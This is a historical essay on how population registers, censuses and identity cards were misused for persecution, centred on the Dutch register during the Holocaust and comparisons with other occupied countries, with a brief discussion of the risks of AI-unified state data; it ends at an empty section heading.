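# Historical misuse of population registries and the risks of AI-unified state data

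## Population registers and how they have been misused

A population register is a continuously updated official record of each resident of a country, usually with a current address. Governments use it for tasks such as drawing up voter rolls and paying benefits. Some governments and occupying powers have also used registers, censuses and similar files to find people they meant to expel, imprison or kill. The documented cases range from the removal of Native Americans in the 1830s to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and most date from the Second World War.

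### Censuses, registers, numbers and cards

A census counts the whole population at one date, normally for statistical purposes, and governments usually promise to keep individual answers confidential. President Taft promised that the 1910 United States census had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". *Official Statistics and Statistical Ethics*, by the statistician William Seltzer, traces statistical confidentiality in the United States to the 1890s, when officials wanted accurate figures from businesses that feared their rivals, journalists and Congress. United Nations principles now require individual data collected for any official statistics to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes", as quoted in Seltzer's encyclopedia entry *Data Collection, Ethical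 Issues in*.

Officials record births, marriages and deaths in a civil register as they happen, and in most countries the law requires people to report them. The entry leads to a legal document, such as a birth certificate, that a person can use to prove age, parentage and often citizenship. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the first nationwide system began in France in 1539 and drew on the registers of the Catholic Church, and the second began in Sweden in 1631. A civil register does not record moves from one town to another, so it is a poor guide to where people live now.

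A population register fills that gap because it is a file of people. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Population registers* gives the standard definition, which dates from 1969: "a mechanism of continuous recording, and/or of coordinated linkage, of selected information" about each resident. The basic entries are date and place of birth, sex, citizenship, marital status, and dates of arrival and departure. Links to other files can add language, ethnicity, education and occupation. Because the definition includes linkage, a register need not hold all the information itself. Nor does it have to be a single file, since a country can connect its local registers and treat the result as a national one.

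An identity number lets different offices recognise the same person. Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2022) compares two ways of issuing these numbers. A state can give each resident one universal code that every agency uses, or it can use separate numbers for each sector, so that the health service and the tax office identify the same person by different codes. In the second system, the state keeps a separate matching file that translates between the codes when one agency sends a request to another.

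People carry some of this information on identity cards, which a police officer can read without going to the file. An early, crude version was used on the San Carlos reservation in what is now Arizona. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes an officer's memoir of the census there in 1884, after which the authorities gave residents numbered brass tags. The tag's shape indicated the tribe, a letter indicated the band, and a number identified the person, whose name was recorded in a book. Every man had to wear his tag at all times. When an officer later wanted some deer poachers, he walked silently down a line of men and picked them out by looking only at their tags.

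States keep building such systems because they have real benefits. The UN Statistics Division lists voting, education, social insurance, welfare, the assignment of residents to health clinics, military service and "police and court reference" among the uses of a population register. The IUSSP, an international association of population researchers, notes that one of the UN's development goals is legal identity for everyone by 2030. People without papers may be unable to claim services that require them, and WiSER's *Population Registers, Ethics and Human Rights* warns that digital registers can exclude vulnerable groups from basic rights as well as give them access. Population data have also helped to convict perpetrators of atrocities. Seltzer and Anderson point to statistical evidence in the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

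Registers also make censuses cheaper. *Assessing the quality of register based population censuses* reports that in 1980 Denmark became the first country to compile a census entirely from registers, and that Finland cut the cost of its census by more than 90% between 1980 and 1990 by switching to registers too. But when statistics come from administrative files, a promise like Taft's can protect only the statistical copy. The originals stay in use for taxes, benefits and policing.

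### Macrodata, mesodata, microdata and staff

Seltzer and Anderson distinguish four ways a statistical system can help a persecutor. Their list is broader than the usual concern about official data, which is with names and addresses.

Macrodata are statistics for large areas such as countries, provinces or cities. Statistical offices publish them routinely. They are useful for planning and propaganda but usually have little value for operations on the ground. At the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where Nazi officials planned the murder of Europe's Jews, participants had a table of Jewish populations by country. Søbye's *Jewish persecution during World War II* traces the table's figure of 1,300 for Norway to the Norwegian census of 1930. Søbye does not think that a missing figure would have stopped anything, though it might have delayed the planners. The punched-card machines of the period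 also mostly produced macrodata. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the Nazi government could use them to find out how many Jews lived in a given German city, but the perpetrators located individuals using paper records and local knowledge.

Mesodata are statistics for areas small enough to guide field operations. A table showing that forty members of a group live on one city block names nobody, but a patrol could use it to decide where to start looking for them. Whether a total counts as mesodata or macrodata depends on the place and the purpose. A total for a small village may be usable as it stands, while a total for a large city would first need to be broken down by ward or block. Legal protection tends not to cover mesodata. Seltzer observes that confidentiality law in the United States covers only identifiable microdata, so the main restraint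 on the use of small-area tables is the conscience of the statisticians.

Microdata are records about identifiable individuals. They become dangerous when they link a name and address, or an identity number, to information that shows the person belongs to a particular group.

Statistical offices have given the fourth kind of help by lending staff and expertise, and their directors have volunteered ideas. In October 1941 the head of Romania's Central Institute of Statistics, Sabin Manuila, sent the country's leader, Marshal Antonescu, a plan for population exchanges that would make Romania ethnically homogeneous, as Achim describes in *The Romanian Population Exchange Project Elaborated by Sabin Manuila in October 1941*. Seltzer and Anderson looked at the motives of six officials from other wartime cases and judged that career opportunism and professional zeal counted for more than ideology,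 patriotism or fear. They fault one of the six, Gunnar Jahn, the director of Norway's Central Bureau of Statistics, for proposing a major new data collection under the occupation. Søbye reports that Jahn belonged to a resistance group from 1941 and was imprisoned in 1944 for supporting the resistance, so sympathy with the occupiers can hardly have motivated his proposal.

### The documented cases

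Seltzer and Anderson's table lists ten cases of misuse, six of them from the Holocaust. Those six include Germany, Poland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, the occupiers took over an unusually complete register. The other four cases are the removal and control of Native Americans in the nineteenth century, the forced migration of minorities in the Soviet Union, the internment of Japanese Americans, and the genocide in Rwanda. The Census Bureau supplied block-level counts for the internment, and local offices in Rwanda had recorded each resident's ethnicity before the genocide.

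The cases differ a good deal. The War Department took censuses of the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835 in connection with their expulsion from lands east of the Mississippi, so those records were not diverted from an innocent purpose. Soviet officials several times used individual census returns to identify minorities for deportation, but by 1937 Stalin seems to have had other sources for names and to have used the census mainly to see how the policies were working. In France and Norway, the accusations against the heads of the statistical agencies concern proposals for new data collection, because the list also includes attempts to build systems that invited misuse.

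Seltzer and Anderson's ten cases can show how the misuse works once a state or an occupier has decided on it, but not how often registers lead to persecution. They started from known atrocities and looked for the data behind them, so their list leaves out any country that has kept a register for a century without incident. They do not treat the list as complete, and name apartheid South Africa as one of several places that still needed a full review. F. W. de Klerk called that country's Population Registration Act the "cornerstone" of the apartheid system.

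### From an entry in a file to an arrest

Persecution that relies on records takes five steps: someone records who belongs to the group, someone combines and searches the files, someone with authority over the files permits their use, police or soldiers find the people identified, and they act against them. Søbye describes all five steps in Norway under German occupation, though they did not occur in that order.

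Norwegian censuses counted Jews long before the war, starting in 1866, when there were 25 in the country. The census totals did not identify individuals, and in 1942 the authorities made their own list of names. In January they ordered Jews to report to the police and have a letter J stamped in their passports, for which the Ministry of Police had bought 700 rubber stamps. In February everyone with a J had to fill in a form entitled "Jews in Norway". The J is an example of a group field, an entry that states a person's ethnicity, race, religion or similar category.

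In May 1940 the Germans told the Oslo police to confiscate radios that belonged to Jews, and supplied lists of likely owners that were far from complete. The police compiled better lists with help from the telegraph service, which issued radio licences and kept a register of licence-holders. Record linkage means deciding which records in different files describe the same person. Its typical error is the false match, which attaches a record to the wrong person or flags someone the searchers did not mean to find.

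The licence register is also an example of repurposing, the use of records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Somebody has to allow it, and the telegraph official who faced the police could not easily refuse. Leif Konstad, who ran the Central Passport Authority, did manage to keep its register of refugees from the police, though he was known for being strict with socialist asylum seekers. On 9 April 1940, the day of the invasion, the head of the Labour Party's refugee office asked Konstad to help get rid of the register. Konstad handed it over at once, and the other man buried it. German police came for the files a few days later and got nothing, even after repeated interrogations. Søbye believes this saved many lives.

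For most Norwegian Jews there was no such interruption. Police arrested the men on 26 October 1942 and the women, children and elderly a month later. The authorities deported 767 people from Norway, and 26 came back. Søbye attributes this to the German deportation orders and a Nazified Norwegian police force that was ready to make the arrests, as well as to the records.

### Reach

How much difference the records make depends on how many people a persecutor can find with them. Reach is the share of a targeted group that the persecutor finds by means of the records, and it is simple arithmetic:

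reach = share identified × share with a current address × share caught when sought

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous one. In an invented group of 1,000 people, the records identify 95% as members, 90% of those have a current address on file, and the police catch half of the people they look for. The police therefore catch 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 428 people. If the records identified only 30% of the group and nothing else changed, the police would catch 135. Because the shares multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and outdated addresses can protect people as effectively as a missing group field can.

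In practice, changing one factor usually changes others. People who stay off a register because they distrust the authorities are probably also quicker to hide, so adding them to it would lead to fewer arrests per name. The police would also have more time for each address in the second version of the example, where they have 270 to visit instead of 855. If that raised the share caught from 0.5 to 0.7, arrests would rise from 135 to 189, which is still less than half of the 428 in the first version.

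Reach also leaves out people whom a persecutor finds in other ways, so a high death toll does not prove high reach. The Holocaust Memorial Museum stresses that neighbours often pointed out Jewish homes and informers often denounced people in hiding. By the museum's figures, about three quarters of the Jewish victims came from Poland, the Baltic states or the Soviet Union, and many of them belonged to largely Jewish communities that the killers could locate without a register.

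### Unified state data

Norway's radio licences were not a population register, and Seltzer and Anderson left a similar episode off their list for that reason. In Sri Lanka in 1983, rioters apparently found Tamils' homes and businesses using lists drawn from voting and tax records. Almost any official file with names and addresses can be used to target people, and combining it with other files makes it more effective.

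Unified state data are the records of several agencies that officials can search together, whether one database holds them all or software connects them. Many governments are unifying their data for ordinary administrative reasons, and UNFPA (2024), the UN's population agency, recommends moving faster to "integrated population data systems", together with rules on data that protect people's rights. AI can read free text, scanned forms and photographs that older search programs could not use, and can assess whether two entries with no number in common describe the same person. Work that once took an office full of clerks, any of whom might delay or hide a file, may need only a handful of people.

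## The Dutch register under German occupation

When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch municipalities had recently moved their population registers onto a separate card for each resident. They had kept registers since 1850, at first in bound volumes arranged by address. Between 1909 and 1920 they changed to loose cards for each family, according to the Delft city archive (Stadsarchief Delft, 2019). *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how far registration helped the Germans deport and kill Jews, dates the individual card to 1938.

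Each entry recorded a person's name, position in the household, date and place of birth, marital status, occupation, the date of each move, and the previous and next place of residence. It also recorded the person's *kerkgenootschap*, or religious congregation, which the Netherlands dropped from its records after the war.

H. W. Methorst and J. L. Lentz promoted the new system. Methorst directed the Central Bureau of Statistics and headed the state inspectorate that supervised the municipal registers. Lentz worked under him as inspector and later took over the inspectorate. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936), published in a German statistical journal, described a population register as a collection of "paper people" that represented the real people at a central point, so that the authorities could find out whatever they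 wished to know about them. Seltzer and Anderson quote Methorst's promise in 1938 that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave", which would simplify municipal administration and help social research.

### The abandoned plan to extract a list

In the summer of 1940, German officials planned to extract a list of Dutch Jews from the municipal cards, although people often say that the Nazis simply seized one. Tammes describes the proposed *Judenprotokoll* as a separate register of every Jew in the country. Mayors would have had to keep it up to date, and the Jews themselves would not have had to do anything.

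Lentz talked the Germans out of it. The cards recorded only whether someone belonged to the Dutch or the Portuguese Israelite congregation, whereas the Germans classified people by their grandparents. Clerks would have had to trace each person's descent through older registers, which Lentz said would take years. He added that the security police lacked the expertise to maintain such a register. Tammes takes this from Lentz's recollections in the file of the post-war inquiry into his conduct, so Lentz had reason to choose his words carefully. His point about grandparents is still sound, because the cards did not record them.

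Hanns Rauter, the commissioner for security, wanted to register everyone down to "quarter-Jews". A list of congregation members would have been much quicker to produce, but it would have left out people who had quit the congregation or never joined. Officials in Zeeland drew up lists of names as early as June 1940, before anyone had issued an order. Rauter said that what to do with the information was "a second question", as quoted in *Ondergang* (Presser, 1965), a history of the persecution by a Dutch Jewish historian who lived through it.

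The Germans built a new file from forms that Jews filled in about themselves. The population register supplied current addresses and a way to check the forms. It also helped persuade people that avoiding registration was pointless.

Presser traces nine drafts of the registration order between August and November 1940. The second, by an official named Rabl, would have required every registered person to fix a placard to the exact centre of their front door. A colleague's secret reply, which the German history-education site Lernen aus der Geschichte (1940) prints in translation, approved of the placard for "full Jews" but objected that the draft covered people with only one Jewish grandparent. Germany's own citizenship law did not go that far. The writer also worried that thousands of people might turn up at Amsterdam's town hall at once and have to go home because nobody had printed the forms.

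The Dutch interior ministry saw the third draft of the order. In October its most senior official, Frederiks, objected in principle and hoped that the Germans would drop the order, but he offered to help solve the practical difficulties if they did not. In November one of his department heads asked why town halls needed a separate list of Jews when clerks could put special tabs on the cards in the existing register and see "at first glance" who was Jewish. The ministry also pressed for registration in writing, to spare people the humiliation of appearing in person.

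The Germans agreed, and the department head noted this with satisfaction. In Presser's view, the Germans gave up nothing with these concessions, since they already preferred written forms as less work. The tabs arguably made matters worse, because they were attached to cards in the population register, where clerks kept the addresses up to date. A separate list would have started to go out of date as soon as it was finished.

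### Order 6/1941

On 10 January 1941, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who headed the occupation government, signed Order 6/1941, which required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte's *Regulation of the Reichskommissar concerning the obligatory registration* (1941), a grandparent whose status was in doubt counted as fully Jewish if he or she had ever belonged to a Jewish religious community. A supposedly racial category thus depended on grandparents' religious membership. The people registering now had to do the genealogical research that Lentz had said would take officials years.

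People required to register had four weeks to do so, or ten in Amsterdam, and paid a fee of one guilder. Anyone who failed to register risked up to five years in prison and the loss of their property. Lentz drafted the detailed instructions, and the mayors carried them out.

The registration form had twenty questions, and Presser calls it a complete description of a person that lacked only a fingerprint and a portrait. The Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection holds the form for Jacob David Perlberg, who lived in The Hague, under the title *Aanmeldingsformulier voor één persoon, die geheel of gedeeltelijk van joodschen bloede is*. It records that he was a tailor, that his spouse was Jewish and that his last place of residence in the German Reich was Hamburg.

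The mayor compared each form with the person's card in the population register and wrote a classification in the top right-hand corner. J meant "full Jew", someone who had three or four Jewish grandparents, or who had two and also had a Jewish spouse or belonged to a Jewish congregation. Other people with two Jewish grandparents counted as half-Jews, and people with one as quarter-Jews.

In March 1941 the interior ministry ruled that the managers of sanatoriums and similar institutions had to register patients who could not register themselves, as Lernen aus der Geschichte's *Letter about the registration of "doubtful cases"* (1941) shows. If managers merely suspected Jewish descent, they could pass what they knew to the mayor, who would make further inquiries. An association of Christian charitable institutions had objected to registering mentally disabled Jewish children. According to Presser,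 the heads of the Dutch ministries discussed whether the association received a state subsidy they could use to pressure it.

### Why almost everyone registered

Presser could not trace a single person who had stayed away, although he assumed some had. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, likewise reports that hardly anyone refused. Seltzer and Anderson, however, think that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews because they avoided registration. At least one refugee, Perlberg, did register. Croes mentions other explanations from the historian Bob Moore: German Jews knew what to expect from a Nazi government, and some held posts in the Jewish administration from which they could delay the deportation of others. These explanations fit better with the near-complete registration that Presser and Croes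 describe.

People registered partly because they did not know what was coming. Presser also mentions fear and pride, noting that some Jews who belonged to no congregation joined one on principle at this time. He adds that people had lived all their lives in an orderly state that already had them on all sorts of cards, and resistance seemed useless because those files survived. Tammes similarly writes that many assumed officials could easily find the same facts in government files or the congregations' membership lists, and that neighbours and colleagues knew anyway. Presser warns that hindsight may have influenced some of these explanations.

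The assumption was correct for members of a congregation, because their cards identified them, but at least partly wrong for others. Someone with three Jewish grandparents and no congregation listed on their card might have been very hard to find from the files, for the reason Lentz had given the Germans. Such people could not easily have known this, and the penalty for guessing wrong was severe.

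Much earlier, just after the Dutch surrender in May 1940, a professor named Posthumus had offered to make an important file disappear, the registration system of Amsterdam's Jewish community. His offer was similar to what Konstad and the refugee office did in Norway, but the community turned it down without hesitation.

### Returns, corrections and totals

Lentz received the first return, from the small municipality of Hardenberg, on 10 February 1941. By the general deadline two weeks later, only 4% of the municipalities with anyone to register had sent theirs. Tammes finds no sign of deliberate delay. Many people had handed in their forms at the last moment, and the certificates issued in exchange had arrived late. At least three municipalities did not subscribe to the official gazette that carried the instructions, and at least seven had not read it properly.

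Three quarters of the municipalities with Jewish residents had reported by 24 March. By early May, 555 of the country's 1,050 municipalities had sent forms, 483 had reported that they had nobody to register, and twelve had not yet responded. Amsterdam had sent 85,516 forms.

Lentz's office then checked the paperwork. Of the 526 municipalities whose returns Tammes could study, 324 received a standard sheet on which the office could tick eleven kinds of fault. Most often, the mayor had merely forgotten to initial the date on which someone received a certificate. But 83 municipalities had omitted the classification or got it wrong on at least one form, and this was the information the Germans most needed. All the mayors soon sent back corrected forms. Tammes found no municipality that had sabotaged the registration.

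To process the results, Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards. In June 1941 his inspectorate told the Germans that sorting would begin very soon and asked whether they wanted any questions answered first. Its published table for 1 October 1941 showed 140,001 "full Jews" and 20,885 half- and quarter-Jews.

Officials had expected between 200,000 and 250,000 people, so the lower total made some of them suspicious. Amsterdam's mayor told Rauter in June that registration there was incomplete, and in August a public notice threatened to send anyone who still had not registered to a camp. Lentz was still asking for forms that had not reached him on 21 August, in *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities in Netherlands* (Lentz, 1941). About 600 more arrived between 26 August and 1 October. Lentz had earlier blamed the estimate, which was partly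 guesswork and made too little allowance for an ageing community with a falling number of births.

He nevertheless kept looking for Jews who had not registered. Early in 1942 he told the Germans that the general card index included unregistered people with names such as Kohn and Levy. In March, on German instructions, he asked mayors to search their registers for cards that showed a Jewish congregation, for Jewish-sounding names and for relatives of known Jews. The search in Alkmaar found one person. Tammes could not establish how many mayors carried out the search or how many people they found.

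A search by name also produces false matches. Presser describes a man with two "Aryan" first names and the surname Mozes, who applied to change his surname and sent in many documents. Officials wanted more, including his great-grandfather's baptismal certificate.

### Marked cards and identity cards

Once a mayor had classified someone, a clerk marked the person's card in the population register and attached a black tab with white letters to it. In a report on the situation as of 27 August 1941, Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended the central register in The Hague to "all branches of the administration", the police and the courts. He stressed its close connection with the ordinary population register, which would let officials record changes of address quickly.

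Lentz also designed a new identity card, and the Germans ordered its introduction in October 1940. *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, from the Dutch digital library DBNL, describes its protection against forgery. Part of the background pattern vanished under a quartz lamp, and the printed text reacted to acetone. The card had a photograph, a signature and a print of the right index finger. German experts considered it much harder to forge than Germany's own. Officials issued it from April 1941 to everyone aged 15 or over, and from January 1942 people had to carry it at all times, according to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*.

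Jews' identity cards carried two black J stamps. Presser, who reproduces the marked page of his own card, could not determine who first proposed the stamp, but a letter from Lentz dated 8 January 1941 already mentions marking Jews' cards. The J served the same purpose as the brass tags at San Carlos. Clerks also wrote each identity card's number and date of issue on the holder's card in the population register, so an officer who checked the register could expose even a perfect forgery.

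Seltzer and Anderson report that Lentz also adapted the general register to create a special one for Roma and Sinti, whom the authorities called Gypsies. They believe the two special registers and the identity cards played an important part in the arrests, and that the fate of the Roma and Sinti was, "if anything, worse than that of the Jews".

### The Amsterdam map and the address lists

In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of where the city's Jews lived. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, municipal officials helping to plan a ghetto counted residents of the Jewish faith and marked the numbers on the map. Tammes, discussing the political scientist James C. Scott's use of the map, says the data came from the compulsory registration. The date fits both accounts, since Amsterdam had sent in most of its forms by then. If the officials instead counted by faith from the existing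 cards, the old congregation entry directly helped the occupier.

The map is a clear example of mesodata. Tammes argues that it was so deadly because the Amsterdam police, under a collaborating chief, Tulp, also had the residents' addresses. The police took thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings.

The *Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung* (Central Office for Jewish Emigration) was responsible for the deportations. For its card index, the Germans made the Jewish Council, through which they passed orders to the Jewish population, provide 25 typists to help copy the registration forms. According to Croes, the typists helped produce two copies of the index, one of them for the Zentralstelle. The copying took months, largely because about 80,000 of the people registered lived in Amsterdam. The security police did not want to wait, so during 1941 they ordered municipalities in one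 province after another to send lists of their Jewish residents.

The addresses on the forms soon began to go out of date. From October 1941 Jews needed German permission to move house, and mayors had to report to the local police anyone who moved without it. In 1942 the security police asked for lists again. Noord-Holland and Zeeland received the order in February, probably so that the police could check addresses before forcing Jews there to move to Amsterdam. Zuid-Holland followed in May and the other provinces in June. The later orders required five copies of an alphabetical list in German, with exact addresses, to reach the Zentralstelle by 15 July. Trains began to leave the transit camp at Westerbork for the death camps in mid-July.

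These repeated requests suggest that Wimmer had exaggerated. Croes writes that mayors had to report changes to both Lentz's office and the security police, while Tammes finds it unclear whether this included changes of address. Either way, the police went back to the town halls for current addresses, since clerks there had been routinely updating the cards, and did not rely on the central file.

Most Jews then either received a summons at their registered address or were taken from it by the police. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews and murdered some 102,000 of them, a heavier toll than anywhere else in occupied western Europe.

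In October 1942, three months into the deportations, Lentz wrote to thank the Germans for their confidence in him and his staff. He cited his inspectorate's motto, roughly "population bookkeeping is service". The following year he asked to resign, but his superiors refused, as EHRI's archive file *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz* (1943) records.

### The count of mixed marriages

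The Germans exempted many Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation. Lentz's tables showed 18,886 "full Jews" in such marriages, a figure his own office thought unreliable. The form had asked whether the person was married to a Jew on 9 May 1940. Many people had misunderstood this group of questions, and officials doubted that a "no" proved the person had a non-Jewish spouse.

In September 1942 the authorities told Jews who believed they were in a mixed marriage to make a new declaration within ten days. About 9,500 people had done so by the end of November, some only when they were already in danger. Tammes found notes on the declarations such as "summons for deportation received" and "partner in Westerbork".

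The first figure was too high, an error that worked in the victims' favour, and Lentz's statisticians helped the Germans find it. Tammes suggests that without the registration and the tables, the Germans might never have noticed the error, and thousands more people might have qualified for exemption. This does not mean that 9,400 people lost an exemption they already had. Some had probably never been in a mixed marriage, others came forward after November, and the rules barred others from making a declaration, including childless men and parents of "fully Jewish" children.

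### Attacks on the registries

Forgers needed help from inside the registration system. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Fatsoenlijk land* recounts that one resistance group got its first blank identity card through an official at the population register in Amstelveen. The largest operation began in July 1942, when Gerrit van der Veen, Willem Arondéus and others founded a centre that printed about 80,000 false cards, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*. The register entries remained a threat to anyone carrying a false card.

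In March 1943, resistance members bombed the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed only part of it, and the Germans executed twelve of them. According to the encyclopedia article *1943 Amsterdam civil registry office bombing*, they probably still saved many Jews from arrest. If so, most of those people were probably in hiding or living under false names. Deportation trains had already been running for eight months, and the Zentralstelle had its own card index and the 1942 address lists, which the bombing could not affect.

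The central files in The Hague survived for another year. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed Kleykamp, the building that housed Lentz's inspectorate, and destroyed most of the original registration forms. Many officials died. The amateur historian Henk Kuilder has concluded that the Dutch government in exile intended these deaths, according to TracesOfWar's *Gerelateerd nieuws aan Monument Bombardement Kleykamp*.

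The raid came too late for most of the people on the forms. According to TracesOfWar's *Anti-Jewish measures in the Netherlands since 1940*, the last remaining Jews were transported from Amsterdam to Westerbork in September 1943, although people in hiding and some with exemptions were still in the country. Those in hiding still had reason to fear the files. In May 1944 the authorities introduced a new ration card and tied it to identity checks, so that Jews in hiding and members of the resistance could not get food.

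After the liberation, the Dutch government apparently wanted no incriminating material in its archives. Croes reports that it destroyed the remaining registration papers and, in April 1946, told municipalities to send in every population card with a J on it for destruction. Many town halls still had copies of the lists they had typed for the German police. Croes and Tammes later compared those lists with a memorial book of the dead to work out how many Jews had survived in each of 306 municipalities.

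## How much registration changed death rates

About 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died under German occupation, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The Netherlands also had the most thorough population register of the three, though this alone doesn't prove that the register caused the higher death rate. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data*, an article on data collection in genocides, suggests that the death rates may be evidence of how effective the Dutch system was.

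The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom made a fuller version of the argument in the 1980s. As Croes summarises it, Blom thought Jews in the Netherlands were at a disadvantage because the country had a civilian occupation government in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, few forests to hide in, no friendly border, and a population used to obeying officials. But he gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete registration and its identity card. Other scholars have ranked the causes differently. *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas* (Griffioen and Zeller, 1998) traces explanations back to 1951, when Léon Poliakov pointed to the influence of the SS. The sociologist Helen Fein argued in 1979 that Belgian officials had cooperated less than Dutch ones, and that Jewish resistance groups in Belgium had joined forces with the national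 resistance early on.

Norway and Denmark widen the comparison.

| Country | Jewish population | Share killed | Registration of Jews | Government during the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 75% | Forms in 1941, marked cards in the population register | German civilian |
| Belgium | 66,000 | about 40% | Separate municipal registers of Jews, 1940–41 | German military |
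| Norway | 1,800 | about 40% | Forms in 1942 | German civilian |
| France | 320,000 | about 25% | Police registration in the occupied zone, census in the unoccupied zone | German military in the north and west, French government at Vichy |
| Denmark | 8,000 | under 10% | None | Danish until August 1943 |

The only country that did not register Jews had by far the lowest death rate, which seems to support the argument. But death rates in the four that did ranged from 25% to 75%, and the quality of their records does not explain the differences well.

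Every Belgian municipality took part. According to Tammes, Antwerp hired forty temporary staff, who copied changes from the ordinary population register onto the cards of Jewish residents every day. Brussels hired twenty and made two copies of each card. The association that the Germans had imposed on Belgium's Jews later registered them again. Tammes thinks that the Belgian and Norwegian records may have been slightly less accurate than the Dutch ones, but not enough to explain the gap in deaths.

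Like the Netherlands, Norway had a German civilian government, and its Jews had to fill in forms and carry papers marked with a J. Unlike the Netherlands, it had a long border with neutral Sweden, and hundreds of Jews fled across it when Norwegian police began seizing Jews on the street in the autumn of 1942. The authorities then ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to report their address, and the police used the answers to arrest more than 500 people. Addresses were thus very useful for catching people who had stayed, but much less useful when people could escape to another country.

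### Twenty-one countries and areas

Tammes tested two claims about registration. The first, made by the historians Luebke and Milton, is that registration was necessary for the round-ups, internment and deportation of Jews. If so, few Jews should have died in places where nobody registered them. The second, weaker claim is that registration helped. If so, death rates should have been higher where registration was complete than where it was partial or absent.

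Tammes compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or whose governments collaborated with it, and sorted them into three categories. A straight line fitted to the results has the equation:

death rate in per cent = 48.8 + 10.6 × category

| Category | Lowest death rate | Highest death rate | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration before deportation and killing | 18% (Bulgaria) | 92% (Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece) | 59.4% |
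| 2. Registration partial or only afterwards | 50% (Romania) | 95% (Latvia) | 70.0% |
| 3. No registration | under 10% (Denmark) | 90–100% (the other three areas) | 80.6% |

Along the line, death rates rise as registration becomes less complete, which is the opposite of what both claims imply. The slope has a p-value of 0.196, so if registration and death rates were unrelated, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about one time in five.

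The first claim fails this test. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary, and Tammes found several places without a general registration where the killers murdered nearly everyone. The second claim is harder to dismiss. With 21 observations, a p-value of 0.196 implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −6 to +27 points per category. At the lower end, a fully registered area would have a death rate about 12 points higher than an unregistered one. Tammes found no evidence for an effect of that size, but the data are too few to exclude it.

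### Killing without lists

Most of the counterexamples come from the territories Germany invaded in the summer of 1941. The *Einsatzgruppen*, mobile killing units of the SS and police, followed the army and shot most victims in or near the places where they lived. More than two million Jews died in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus. Fein believes that most of the people these units shot had never been registered.

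In Riga, the capital of Latvia, arrests began in July 1941, and the killers shot 6,378 people in the Bikernieki forest over the following months. Tammes thinks that Latvian nationalists and local policemen probably told the killers whom to take. The Germans registered Riga's Jews only in September, to move them into a ghetto, and counted 29,602 in October. Between 30 November and 8 December they shot 24,000 people from the ghetto.

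In Vilnius, Lithuania, the most recent census was ten years old. The Germans urgently asked the Jewish Council for a list of residents in August 1941 but never got one. They still drove the Jews into a ghetto in September, and used the number of ration cards to estimate how many there were. In Zhytomyr, Ukraine, they ordered all Jews to move into the existing Jewish quarter and had killed everyone there by September.

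These communities often lived close together, and neighbours or local police were willing to point people out. A survivor from Kavala recalled that registration there was unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

The Germans had no list of Denmark's Jews and tried to get one. On 31 August 1943, thieves took Jewish community papers from the law office of the community's chairman. The community's board moved its records to public archives on 8 September, so German soldiers found little when they raided its offices nine days later. The Germans planned to arrest the country's Jews at the end of the month, but the plan leaked. Rabbi Marcus Melchior warned the congregation in the synagogue and told people to spread the news. It travelled quickly because almost the whole community lived in Copenhagen. Resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

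The lack of a complete list probably helped, but even with one the police would have found most of the addresses empty. In Rome in October 1943, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, a list of names from the interior ministry and a map of the city. But rumours of the operation had been going round for days, and many people there had also left or hidden already.

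### Where the Germans chose to register people

The biggest problem with the comparison is that registration was most common where other conditions held death rates down. In western Europe the Germans wanted quiet, functioning economies, so they left the local civil service in place, proceeded cautiously and registered Jews before taking harsher measures. Registration was least common in the east, where they ruled by terror and could start shooting within days, with few restraints and many local helpers. A comparison across the whole continent would therefore make registration look harmless even if it had caused many deaths.

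The slope reverses if the comparison covers only the five countries of north-western Europe. The four that registered Jews have an average death rate of about 45%, against less than 10% for Denmark, which did not. But the reversal depends entirely on Denmark, which also differed in other ways. It kept its own government until a month before the planned arrests, and its Jews were warned and could reach Sweden by a short boat trip.

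Bulgaria gives a cleaner contrast because its government registered Jews both at home and in the part of Greece it occupied, around Kavala. In February 1943 Bulgaria agreed with Dannecker to deport 20,000 people from its new territories. A few months later the Jews of Sofia also faced deportation, but it did not go ahead. The gap between Tammes's death rates, 18% for Bulgaria and 92% for Kavala, reflects a political decision about whom to hand over and has little to do with the records in the two places.

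The figures themselves are also a problem, and Tammes presents them with some reserve. Death rates are more accurate for places that had a registration, because historians know how many people lived there beforehand. For other places, they have to combine pre-war counts, numbers of survivors and the killers' own reports. The comparison also gives a small community such as Kavala the same weight as a country with a large Jewish population.

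### Dutch towns under one register

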